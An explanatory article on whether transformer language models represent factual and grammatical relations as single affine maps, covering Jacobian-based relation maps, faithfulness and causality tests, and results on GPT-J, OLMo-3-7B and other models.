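# One linear map per relation or many? How language models represent relations such as "capital of"

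## What does it mean for a relation to have one linear map?

"Miles Davis plays the trumpet" states a fact with three parts: a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). Databases called knowledge graphs store facts as triples like this. Triples are also useful for studying language models, because a model that continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" has somehow mapped the subject to the object. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) investigates what function does this. For some relations, a very simple function closely approximates it. This function multiplies the vector that represents the subject by a fixed matrix, then adds a fixed vector to get a vector that represents the object. The same matrix and added vector should then map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Carol Jantsch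 to the tuba.

This method fails badly for other relations. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) fitted one such function per relation on OLMo-3-7B. The function's top answer matched the model's own 87.5% of the time for the capitals of countries, but 7.5% of the time for the fathers of people. Several functions might still cover a relation that one does not, with each function handling some of the subjects. Whether that result would be informative or trivial depends on what counts as "several".

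### Hidden states and maps

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and each layer of the model revises these vectors in turn. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of two models studied in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026), a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. When a subject has several tokens, as "Miles Davis" does, researchers usually take the hidden state at the last one ("Davis") as the subject vector. By the middle layers, this vector carries much more than a name. Hernandez and colleagues describe the vector for Miles Davis as encoding that he played the trumpet, along with other facts such as his birth in Alton, Illinois. A map for one relation therefore has to extract one fact and ignore the others.

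At the far end, the model turns its last hidden state into a prediction. Every token y in the vocabulary has a fixed vector of its own, the unembedding g(y). The model takes the dot product of the final hidden state f(x) with each unembedding and converts the results into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here x is the text so far, and the sum runs over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary. The model ranks "trumpet" first if its dot product with the final state is the largest. A map from subjects to objects therefore has some room for error, since its output only has to land in the region where the right token scores highest.

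A linear map multiplies a vector s by a matrix W. An affine map also adds a constant vector b, giving Ws + b. The constant can move every subject vector into the region for musical instruments, for example, while Ws distinguishes one musician from another. The constant contributes more for some relations than for others. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) compared the two kinds of map on the model GPT-J. On 14 relations between word forms, Ws alone reproduced the model's top token in 90% of cases and the affine version in 95%. On the remaining relations, which concern word meanings and encyclopedic facts, the figures were 40% and 61%. The literature calls both kinds "linear", but for facts about the world the term nearly always has to mean affine. A relation map is therefore an affine function Ws + b meant to map every subject vector of one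 relation to its object.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that language models represent concepts as directions or other linear structure in their hidden states. The idea that a relation is a single affine map is one of several versions of this hypothesis.

### Relations as matrices by design

The idea is older than today's language models. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) proposed representing each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrix by the subject's vector gives approximately the object's vector. The purpose was to infer facts missing from the data. In an example from *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2001), a program that learns that Alberto's father is Pietro and that Pietro's brother is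 Giovanni should conclude that Giovanni is Alberto's uncle.

Their simplest case is arithmetic modulo 10, in which counting starts again at 0 after 9. The subjects and objects are the integers 0 to 9, and the relations are operations such as "+1" and "+3". We can represent each number k as a vector of length one at an angle of 36k degrees, which spaces the ten numbers evenly around a circle. Adding 1 is then a rotation by 36 degrees, and adding 3 is a rotation by 108 degrees. A rotation by an angle θ is multiplication by the matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), so it is a linear map with no constant term. To compute 4 + 3, we rotate the vector for 4, which is at 144 degrees, by 108 degrees. The result is at 252 degrees, which is the vector for 7. The same matrix adds 3 to all ten numbers, with no special rule for passing 10. For 9 + 3, it rotates the vector at 324 degrees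 to 432 degrees, which is the same angle as 72 degrees, the position of 2.

A person could write down that layout by hand. Paccanaro and Hinton's program learned its own layout from data in which the numbers were arbitrary symbols. With nine operations (adding or subtracting 1 to 4, and adding 0) there are 90 facts. The program trained on 70 of them and then completed all 90 correctly. In its solution, "+1" is a rotation by about −108 degrees and "+3" a rotation by about 36. These angles are consistent because three rotations of −108 degrees make −324, which is the same as 36. The numbers are arranged around the circle in a different order, with 3 next to 0. Whether a matrix is right for "+3" therefore depends on the vectors it multiplies.

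Whether any matrix can represent a relation also depends on the vectors. Paccanaro and Hinton added multiplication and division to a version without the wrap-around. In two dimensions, the additions and subtractions came out right, but the matrices for multiplying and dividing sent every number to the origin. In three dimensions, the program found a perfect solution.

To learn vectors and matrices together, the program could not just shrink the distance between the computed point and the right answer, since setting everything to zero would achieve that. It maximised the probability of the right answer b against all known concepts v, where R is the relation's matrix and a the subject's vector:

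exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σ exp(−‖Ra − v‖²)

The method also worked on family relationships. On two family trees with 112 facts in all, and with vectors of only three dimensions, the program correctly completed 12 facts held out of training. These included both aunts of a boy called Colin, though no training fact identified either woman as his aunt. *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, by Paccanaro and Hinton, reports that most of the program's wrong answers on a larger, real family tree came from treating "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which makes a man his own brother.

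This scheme included the matrices by design. The program could get from a subject to an object only by applying a matrix, so training had to arrange the vectors to make that work. A language model contains no matrix for "plays the instrument". Many nonlinear layers separate the subject vector from the final hidden state. Researchers estimate a relation map afterwards, from the model's derivatives or from examples, and it may turn out that no such map exists.

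A model also may not use the computation that the arrangement of its vectors suggests. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a small network, trained only on modular addition, that learned to represent numbers as angles on a circle and to add the angles. Llama-3.1-8B also represents the months on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and converting 14 to February in later layers, rather than by rotation. They tested this causally by copying the relevant part of the hidden state from a question about months into a plain addition problem. The model then gave the month question's unconverted sum in more than 60% of cases (counting answers that were too high by exactly 100), and never a month.

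### One map, several maps, one map per fact

Claims about relation maps differ in how large a set of facts one map has to cover. There are four levels.

- (a) One map per relation: there is a pair W, b such that, for every subject of the relation, Ws + b gives the object.
- (b) A few maps per relation: the subjects fall into a few groups, and for each group there is a pair W, b that gives the object for every subject in the group.
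- (c) One map per fact: for every subject there is a pair W, b such that Ws + b gives the object.
- (d) One map for several relations: there is a pair W, b that gives the object for every subject of every relation in some set.

Levels (a) and (c) use almost the same words, but the difference in order changes the meaning. For example, everyone was born on some day, but it does not follow that there is some day on which everyone was born.

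A function has one output per input, so a single map cannot send France to Paris for "capital of" and to French for "official language". Two relations can therefore share the same map only if they have no subjects in common or give the same object for each subject they share. Relations can more easily share parts of a map or computation. Because a separate matrix for every relation requires many parameters, Paccanaro and Hinton suggested building the matrices as weighted sums of a smaller set of basis matrices. The adding mechanism that Feucht and colleagues found uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, as one step in a longer computation.

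That every fact has a map of its own is trivially true. Let F be the function that the model computes from subject vector to final state, and let J be its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, at one subject s₀. Close to s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀)

which has the form Ws + b, and at s₀ itself the approximation is exact. As Xia and Kalita point out, this presupposes only that F is differentiable. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, took the point to its limit. By freezing a model's nonlinear terms at the values they take for one particular input, Golden obtained a set of matrices that reproduces the model's output for that input with a relative error of about one in a million. The matrices are different for every input and fail even for close neighbours. For networks whose nonlinear parts are themselves made of straight pieces, a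 patchwork of maps follows from the construction: *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (2020) describes how such a network cuts its input space into regions and applies a fixed affine map in each. If "many maps" means no more than this, it is true of any such network, whatever the network has learned.

If W is zero and b is the final state for "trumpet", the map gives the right answer for Miles Davis, and no derivatives are needed. Making one such map for every object produces a lookup table written as affine maps. Valer and colleagues note a related degenerate case in their own tests, where zero weights and a suitable constant perfectly fit a model that gives the same answer for every subject.

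The claim that a relation has one map can also be empty if the map has too much freedom. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an affine map can send any 4,097 points in general position to any targets. The relations in Rohweder and colleagues' study have between 19 and 994 facts each, so one could shuffle the instruments among the musicians at random and still find a W and b that fit every pair. A perfect fit to known facts is therefore no evidence for the claim. The map has to be tested on subjects that were not used to fit it, so Hernandez and colleagues estimate each map from eight examples and try it on others.

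### When a split into groups is informative

Requiring each map to work on unseen subjects rules out one map per fact, because a group of one has no unseen members. It does not rule out the lookup table, which can put all trumpeters in one group and give that group a constant map to "trumpet". This map is right about every trumpeter, including those not used to set it up. The problem is that choosing the map for Miles Davis requires already knowing that he plays the trumpet.

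This difficulty appeared early in work on knowledge graphs. In *Learning Entity and Relation Embeddings for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2015), Lin, Liu and colleagues argued that one vector per relation is too coarse. They divided each relation's facts into clusters and gave each cluster its own vector. For example, they split "contains" into continents containing countries, countries containing cities, states containing counties, and countries containing universities. The clusters make sense, and they slightly improved the prediction of missing facts. But the clustering required knowing the object, because it used the offset between subject and object. One could have guessed the cluster from the subject alone for a continent, but not for England, which appears with both the town of Darlington and King's College at Cambridge.

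*TransG* (Xiao, Huang and Zhu, 2015) infers the number of components in each relation from the data, and found an average of 8.77 on one standard dataset. Some components separate different senses of a relation. "Has part", for instance, links a table to its leg, but also the Atlantic to New York Bay. Other components seem to sort facts by answer, as when "religion" divides into Catholicism and everything else. *TransG* also uses the subject and object together to pick the main component for a fact.

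These counts also depend on the kind of map each method allows. Both methods look for clusters among offsets, as if a relation were the addition of one fixed vector. On the circle of ten numbers, the step from 0 to 1 points in the opposite direction to the step from 5 to 6, and all ten steps of "+1" differ. Clustering by offset would therefore find up to ten versions of a relation that a single rotation matrix covers. Finding several maps is weak evidence that a relation needs more than one until researchers have tried to fit a single map of the full form Ws + b.

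The rule for choosing the group can also determine the answer. Suppose a classifier uses the subject vector to classify the person as a trumpeter, then selects the constant map for "trumpet". The classifier has found the answer without being given it. If it is linear, it gives each instrument y a score w_y · s + b_y and picks the highest. Together the scores are one affine function of s, so the apparent lookup table is a single map. If the classifier is a large nonlinear network, the maps it selects explain almost nothing.

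So saying that a relation has "many maps" is informative only if we can tell which group a subject belongs to without knowing the object, and each group's map gives the right objects for subjects it was not fitted on. Dividing musicians into jazz players and orchestral players could meet both conditions, provided that each group's map gave the right instruments for new players. Dividing them into trumpeters and guitarists fails the first condition, because the instrument is the object.

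## How is a relation's map extracted and tested?

The number of maps a relation seems to need depends on how researchers estimate a map and what they count as success. Much of the work builds on the method of Hernandez and colleagues, who calculate the map from the model's derivatives instead of training it, so they can estimate a matrix with millions of entries from eight facts.

### From derivatives to a map

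Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, predicts "trumpet". At a middle layer, the token "Davis" has a hidden state s, called the subject vector. At the last layer, the token "the" has a hidden state o, from which the model makes its prediction. To get from s to o, the model runs its remaining layers and carries information from "Davis" to "the". If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, this computation is a function F of s alone, with F(s) = o.

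The Jacobian of F at s records how each number in o responds to a tiny change in each number in s. If both vectors have 4,096 numbers, the Jacobian has nearly 17 million entries. A single fact therefore provides a pair of vectors and also shows how o would change if s moved slightly in any direction.

Close to one subject s₁ with Jacobian J₁, the first-order expansion J₁s + (F(s₁) − J₁s₁) approximates F, as it would any differentiable function. What Hernandez and colleagues propose is much stronger: for some relations, the approximation made at Miles Davis should also work for Carol Jantsch, whose vector is not close by. To smooth out the peculiarities of single subjects, they calculate the Jacobian and the offset at eight subjects and average them:

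W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

Each of the eight prompts begins with the other seven facts, which makes the model more likely to answer with an instrument than with some other plausible word. The averaging assumes that F(s) = Ws + b + ε(s), where the error ε and its derivative both average to zero across subjects.

Eight examples were the most that fitted into the memory of one graphics card, and for most relations the scores levelled off after about five. The examples do not have to be facts that the model knows. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, fitted some maps only on facts that the model got wrong, and these maps worked about as well as those fitted on correct answers. This may be because the derivatives capture how the model looks up an instrument, whichever one it finds.

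The method is slow. Valer and colleagues needed about 30 minutes per relation to get a map for a single layer. Rohweder and colleagues calculate the Jacobian's product with a given vector directly, without writing out the full matrix. This takes a fixed number of passes through the model, whereas the full matrix takes one pass for every dimension.

### Why the slope needs a correction

The averaged matrix W is too small. Hernandez and colleagues compared the change in output that W predicts between two subjects with the change the model actually produces. The actual change was larger by a factor of about 2.5 for athletes' sports, 3.1 for object categories, 4.2 for capital cities and 4.3 for the birthplaces the model associates with first names. F is therefore flatter at the subjects themselves than along the path between them. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation,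 which rescales hidden states to a standard size, so that changes in the scale of the input do not carry over to the output.

Their remedy is to multiply W by a constant β:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

With β set to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J, the map's top token matched the model's in 59% of cases on average, compared with 43% with no correction (β = 1) and 52% with β = 5. Setting β to 0, which leaves only the constant b, gave 17%.

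Rohweder and colleagues observe that without enough scaling, the constant part b dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject. For example, suppose that b gives "guitar" a score of 5 and "trumpet" a score of 3, and that Ws for Miles Davis adds 1 to "trumpet" and nothing to "guitar". With β = 1, "guitar" scores higher, 5 to 4. With β = 2.25, "trumpet" scores higher, 5.25 to 5.

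Multiplying W by β to make this correction introduces an error. A map estimated from one subject s₁ should give F(s₁) at s₁, but it now gives F(s₁) + (β − 1)J₁s₁. Rohweder and colleagues avoid this by also using β in the constant, which becomes the mean of F(sᵢ) − βJᵢsᵢ. A map from one subject then gives F(s₁) at s₁ for any β.

Studies also differ in how they choose β. Merullo and colleagues pick a separate β for each relation, as do Rohweder and colleagues, while Xia and Kalita use 7 throughout their dataset of word pairs. A separate β adds one more number to tune for each map, so scores from different studies are not strictly comparable.

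### Faithfulness

To test a map, researchers apply it to new subjects and read its output with the model's own decoder D, which turns a final hidden state into a score for every token t. The map is faithful for a subject s if the highest-scoring token is the same as the model's:

argmax D(βWs + b) = argmax D(F(s))

Here argmax picks out the token with the highest score. Faithfulness is the share of test subjects for which this equation holds.

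Faithfulness is measured against the model's own answers, whether or not they are true, so a perfectly faithful map would also reproduce the model's mistakes. A high score is also easy to get if the model gives the same token for most subjects. Merullo and colleagues prefer the causality score because models early in training often repeat one token, and *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns similarly about default answers.

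### Causality and the inverted map

A map might also read information that is present in the subject vector but that the model never uses. Causality tests for this by changing the vector. Suppose we want GPT-J to answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Cat Stevens, with subject vector s′ and final state o′, gives that answer. If the map is right about both musicians, then

o = βWs + b

o′ = βWs′ + b

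Subtracting the first line from the second removes b and leaves o′ − o = βW(s′ − s). Solving for the difference between the subjects gives the edit:

Δs = s′ − s = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, Hernandez and colleagues leave out the factor 1/β, because larger edits worked better. They replace s with s + Δs, let the rest of the model run as usual, and count a success if the top token is now "guitar":

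argmax D(F(s + Δs)) = "guitar"

Causality is the share of such edits that succeed. Because b cancels, the score depends only on W. The map only supplies the edit, and the model produces the final answer.

Using the inverse W⁻¹ can amplify noise. The singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, breaks W into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. The amounts of stretching are the singular values, and inverting W means dividing by them. Suppose W stretches one direction by 10 and another by 0.01, and the difference o′ − o contains a signal of 5 along the first direction and noise of 0.1 along the second. Dividing gives 0.5 and 10, so the noise in the edit is 20 times as large as the signal.

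Hernandez and colleagues therefore use a low-rank pseudoinverse, which inverts the directions with the largest singular values and ignores the rest. Causality improved as they kept more directions, up to about 256, and then declined. The best number varied by relation, from 17 for the gender of first names to 243 for the opposites of adjectives. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) also inverts relation maps, to find a direction for each object, such as "located in France". The best results on Llama-2-7B came from keeping about 200 of 4,096 directions, so over 95% of the directions in W are more harmful than useful for editing. This suggests that only a small part of the subject vector matters for any one relation.

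### The original experiment

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations: 26 factual ones, eight about common sense, six about language and seven about biases, such as the gender that a model associates with an occupation. For each model, they kept only the facts that it gave correctly, which left 4,652 of the 9,696 factual pairs for GPT-J. This filter makes failures easier to interpret, because whenever a map gives the wrong capital, the model itself gave the right one. The scores therefore cover only facts that the model gave correctly.

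For each relation, they repeated the procedure with 24 random draws of eight examples and averaged the results. Averaging matters most for relations with little data. "Capital city", for example, has only 24 countries, so eight examples leave 16 for testing, and one country changes the score by about six percentage points. They compared only the first token of each object, so two universities whose names start with "University" count as the same answer.

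They also had to choose a layer from which to take the subject vector. For athletes' sports, the map worked well from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. It did not fail in later layers when they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came directly after the name. Their explanation is that late layers stop holding facts about the subject and start predicting the next word, which is the sport only if it directly follows the name. For each relation, they searched for the layer and the number of inverted directions that gave the highest causality. Merullo and colleagues also choose the layer by causality, but Rohweder and colleagues choose it by faithfulness on the same subjects that they then score, so their figures may be somewhat inflated.

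The wording of the prompt made little difference. Faithfulness stayed between 84% and 87% across four ways of asking for a capital. A more serious worry is that prompts such as "The capital of France is" state the relation before the subject, so the subject vector might already be specialised for capitals. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues applied their maps to subject vectors from prompts that contained only the subject's name, and got similar results.

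### What simpler methods miss

Hernandez and colleagues compared their map with four alternatives, each of which leaves out something different. All four were less faithful for every type of relation.

One alternative skips the map and applies the decoder directly to the subject vector s, as if s were already the final state. If this worked, the model would only have to pass the object along unchanged. Its low faithfulness shows that s does not hold the object in a form the decoder can use.

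Another method adds a fixed vector to s, the average difference between o and s over the examples. This is the idea behind the word arithmetic in which "Madrid" is roughly "Paris" minus "France" plus "Spain". It moves every subject by the same amount, so it cannot pick out the part of the vector that concerns instruments and discard the part that concerns birthplaces. Its poor results show that the matrix is necessary, though how necessary depends on the relation. Xia and Kalita found that additions of this kind could not reproduce word forms such as plurals. But in a test of Llama-7B in several languages, adding the map's constant to the subject vector gave the right colour for things 45% of the time, compared with 70% for the full map and 19% for the matrix alone.

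The Jacobian method produces a less faithful map when applied to the subject's embedding, the vector that a token has before any layer has processed it. This embedding identifies the word but contains little else. The drop in faithfulness shows that the map depends on information that the early layers add, and does more than translate names into answers. For the gender of first names and the election years of presidents, however, the embedding gave more effective edits than any later layer.

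The remaining alternative is ordinary linear regression, fitted to the same eight pairs of s and o. It has the same form as the relation map and could in principle find the same W and b. But eight subjects differ from each other in at most seven independent directions, so the regression provides no information about the others, while the Jacobian covers them all. The regression's failure is therefore evidence that there were too few examples, and only weak evidence about the model. With more data per relation, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found linear structure by training, and Valer and colleagues trained probes that detect linear relations the Jacobian map misses.

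A further experiment tests whether a subject vector still contains a fact when the model is about to output a falsehood. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then let it complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer in 2% of 11,891 cases. When they applied the relation map to the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases. In those cases, the hidden state still contained the fact in a form that the map could decode, even when the model repeated the error.

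### How averaging can hide two good maps

The Jacobian method always produces one map per relation, even if the model treats two groups of subjects differently. A one-dimensional example shows what happens then. Let subjects and objects be single numbers, and let

F(s) = s if s is negative

F(s) = 3s if s is positive

Suppose four subjects are at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and their objects are at −2, −1, 3 and 6. The linear map s ↦ s is exact for the negative subjects, and s ↦ 3s is exact for the positive ones. The split is also informative, because we can tell from the subject's sign which map to use before we know the object.

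The derivative is 1 at the two negative subjects and 3 at the two positive ones, which gives an average slope of 2. The offset F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ is zero at all four. The averaged map is therefore 2s:

| Subject | True object | Averaged map, 2s | Best single line, 2s + 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −4 | −2.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |

The averaged map gets all four objects wrong, although each slope that went into it was exactly right. No single β corrects all four. With β = 0.5 the map becomes s, which is right only for the negative subjects, and with β = 1.5 it becomes 3s, which is right only for the positive ones. The two groups are obvious from the four slopes before averaging.

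Faithfulness requires a map to pick the right object, not to output its exact value. If we match each output to the nearest object, the averaged map is right for −2 and 1 and wrong for −1 and 2, so it scores 50%. A relation that two linear maps fit perfectly could therefore score the same as one that is linear for only half its subjects.

The last column of the table shows another problem with the averaging method. The line that fits the four points best is 2s + 1.5, and each of its outputs is closest to the correct object, so one map is enough under the scoring rule. The method does not find this map. The errors of 2s are 2, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the assumption that they cancel is false. Calculating the constant with the average slope at every subject would have given 1.5, but the method uses each subject's own slope and gets zero. A low score for an averaged map is therefore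 compatible with two exact maps, and also with a single adequate map that the averaging missed.

### What a successful edit proves

On GPT-J, causality averaged 81% across relations and faithfulness about 59%. Causality was higher for almost every relation, which seems odd, since it means the maps were better at changing the model's answers than at predicting them. For the currencies of countries, for example, 98% of edits succeeded, but the map reproduced only 58% of the model's answers.

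Part of the gap arises because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of inverted directions to maximise causality. But the one-dimensional example shows that a gap can arise without any tuning. To change the object of subject −2 from −2 to 6, we divide the difference of 8 by the slope of 2 and add the result, 4, to the subject. This moves the subject to 2, and F(2) is exactly 6, so the edit works even though the map is wrong about every subject. Of the twelve possible edits among the four subjects, eight land nearest to the chosen object and the other four end in a tie. The missing constant doesn't affect the edit because it cancels, and F itself supplies the correct slope once the subject has moved.

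A successful edit shows that the model uses the information that W picks out. Hernandez and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the edit merely writes the answer into the hidden state for later layers to copy. They replaced the subject vector with the final state o′ and, separately, with the decoder's vector for the new object. For the relations they examined layer by layer, these replacements behaved differently from the edit. The edit had nearly the same effect as inserting the other subject's whole vector s′, which is the best result one could expect.

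But an edit only has to move the subject vector into a region where the model gives the new answer. Later nonlinear layers can correct for an edit that is slightly too long or points slightly the wrong way. Causality can therefore be high even if the slope varies between subjects, and high causality does not prove that the model uses Ws + b to find the object. Faithfulness on new subjects is more direct evidence of whether one map covers a relation.

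Failed edits are ambiguous too. Hernandez and colleagues change the subject vector at one layer, but information about the original subject can still reach the answer from states the model computed at earlier layers. More of it can leak through when the edit is made later. Even inserting the whole vector s′ becomes less effective in deep layers. Chanin and colleagues avoid the problem by making the same edit at every layer. They also count an edit as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, whereas Hernandez and colleagues require it to be the top prediction. Merullo and colleagues report both a "hard" score with that stricter requirement and a softer one. Causality scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which criterion was used.

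## For which relations does one map work?

In the first broad survey of relation maps, from 2023, Hernandez and colleagues report robust maps for 48% of their 47 relations. The survey covers GPT-2 XL (released in 2019), GPT-J (2021) and LLaMA-13B (2023), which newer models have long since overtaken. The 48% figure depends on the threshold chosen. GPT-J has scores for 46 of the relations, and for 22 of these (48%) the map is faithful for more than 60% of subjects. If more than 50% were enough, 31 relations (67%) would pass. The scores range from 6% to 98%, with no clear gap between linear and nonlinear relations.

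The relation between companies and their CEOs had the lowest score. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of its answers. Changing the layer or the examples did not help.

The relations rank in a similar order in the other two models. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. It is 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. Whether a relation has a good map therefore seems not to depend only on the particular model.

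### Results on newer models

In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues published a replication on OLMo-3-7B. It covers the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities, such as people, countries and companies. The table compares some of their faithfulness scores with those for GPT-J.

| Relation | Facts in the dataset | GPT-J | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language | 24 | 88% | 100% |
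| Athlete's sport | 318 | 76% | 95% |
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 88% |
| Company's headquarters | 674 | 21% | 54% |
| Country's currency | 30 | 58% | 40% |
| Person's father | 991 | 7% | 7% |
| Person's mother | 994 | 14% | 7% |
| Company's CEO | 298 | 6% | 5% |

The scores for countries are based on very little data. For capitals and languages, Rohweder and colleagues score all 24 countries, including eight whose answers appear in the prompt and another eight from which they estimate the map. Only the remaining eight are new. The 88% for capitals means 21 of the 24 countries. For fathers, the same overlap affects only 16 of 991 people, so it barely changes the score.

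The map scored lower on a harder test of capitals. Rohweder and colleagues assembled 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and for which OLMo-3-7B named both cities correctly. The map found 12 of the 22 capitals. It was right for seven of the nine countries already in the dataset, but for only five of the 13 they added, which appear less often in text. Its errors included Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast, Geneva for Switzerland, and the country's own name for Kazakhstan. Part of the drop may have occurred because this test used the same layer and the same β for every relation instead of choosing the best for each. Even so, the high score for "capital city" is probably due in part to the choice of well-known countries.

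Across the 28 relations, average faithfulness is 52% for GPT-J and 66% for OLMo-3-7B. The gap does not show that newer models are more linear, because Rohweder and colleagues tuned their maps for faithfulness and Hernandez and colleagues tuned theirs for edits. The order of the relations is easier to compare. The two sets of published scores have a rank correlation of about 0.78, and the same three relations (CEO, father and mother) come last in both. A few relations score very differently in the two models. For example, the map from cities to their countries scores 44% in GPT-J and 89% in OLMo-3-7B, while the map from first names to genders scores 80% in GPT-J and 53% in OLMo-3-7B.

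Both studies estimate their maps from derivatives, but *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* uses ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It covers four models with seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 28 relations with at least 41 facts each, which excludes the smallest relations. It fits the maps on three quarters of the facts and tests them on the rest. Average faithfulness was between 53% and 56%, depending on the model, compared with 20% for always giving a relation's most common answer.

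The same study also measures how much closer the map brings the subject's vector to the direction of the object's vector. It takes the cosine between the map's output and the object's vector, which is 1 if they point the same way, and subtracts the cosine between the subject's vector and the object's. Among its example relations, this gain is 0.94 for the countries of landmarks and 0.92 for the constellations of stars, but 0.69 for fathers and 0.62 for CEOs.

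The constellations are more surprising because the derivative-based maps matched the model's answer for only 41% of stars in GPT-J and 47% in OLMo-3-7B. The two results are compatible if the map's output points towards constellations in general but not reliably towards the correct one, such as Orion or Scorpius. Across relations, however, the cosine measure correlates strongly with the faithfulness of the regression maps (0.86 to 0.90).

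### Word forms

Relations between forms of the same word have some of the best maps. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 98% for comparatives, 95% for past tenses and 93% for superlatives. Maps for other word relations were less faithful, at 69% for opposites, 58% for a word's first letter and 57% for its last letter.

Xia and Kalita tested a wider range of word forms with the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. A quarter of the relations involve inflection, such as plurals, and another quarter involve derivation, such as "happy" and "happiness". The rest cover word meanings and encyclopedic facts. The matrix W alone was 90% faithful on the word forms. It even handled irregular words, with "women" and "children" as its top tokens for "woman" and "child".

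The 90% figure is more convincing for inflection than for derivation. Faithfulness compares only first tokens. The first token of a long word like "consciousness" may be just its stem, so a map that repeats the stem can count as correct. When Xia and Kalita sorted the top predictions for one layer, all 42 plurals were full, correct forms. For nouns ending in "-ness", 7 predictions were the full word, 35 were only a stem and 6 were wrong.

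Maps for plurals also exist in other languages, though they are less accurate. In Llama-7B, W alone reproduced 56% of the model's plurals across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, and adding the constant raised this to 68%. The constant contributes far less for plurals than for the colours of things.

A quite different test gives a similar division between word forms and facts. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, extended BATS to 100 pairs per relation. They took word vectors from GloVe, which assigns each word one fixed vector, and from the neural networks RoBERTa and ModernBERT. For each relation they looked for two matrices, L and R, such that

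Ls + Ro = 0

for related words with vectors s and o, but not for unrelated words. Their procedure makes the squared length of Ls + Ro as small as possible on average for the related pairs, while keeping it at 1 or more for every unrelated pair. The remaining average is the error. It was zero for inflection and derivation in all three models, between 0.45 and 0.47 for encyclopedic relations, and between 0.81 and 0.92 for relations of meaning such as part and whole.

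This test is less demanding than faithfulness. The matrices are given the object's vector and only have to recognise a correct pair, whereas a relation map has to produce the object. The word vectors come from words read in isolation, so there is no model prediction to match. The procedure also measures the error on the pairs it used to fit the matrices.

An error of zero means little unless the map is tested on unseen pairs. GloVe vectors have 300 numbers, so a linear map could have zero error on a relation with 100 subjects and one object for each, even if the words were paired at random.

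The larger errors also have a simple cause that has nothing to do with the models. Suppose the data pair India with Hindi, India with English, and Britain with English. If all three pairs satisfy the equation, adding the first and third and subtracting the second gives

L(Britain) + R(Hindi) = 0

so the matrices also accept Britain and Hindi as a pair. No choice of word vectors can prevent this. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues themselves observe that errors are lowest when each word has a single partner. Their results may therefore reflect the structure of the word lists more than the way models represent relations. The stronger evidence for linear word forms comes from GPT-J and Llama-7B, where the maps had to work on new words.

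### One relation in different contexts

A good map should not depend on the exact wording of a question. Hernandez and colleagues varied the wording for four relations, and faithfulness changed little. Besides the small differences for capitals already mentioned, it ranged from 78% to 81% for athletes' sports, from 41% to 46% for occupations and from 92% to 93% for superlatives. But they estimated a new map for each wording, so these figures don't show whether the same map would work for all of them. Their test with subject vectors from prompts that contained only a name is better evidence on this question, because it applied existing maps in a new context.

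Rewording matters more in some models than in others. Valer and colleagues trained linear probes for properties of whole sentences, such as their tense or whether they are true. For truth, they varied the wording of the answers, having the model choose between "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", or "Yes" and "No". The wording made little difference to how well the probes predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers, but a large difference for Gemma-2-2B, especially in the early layers.

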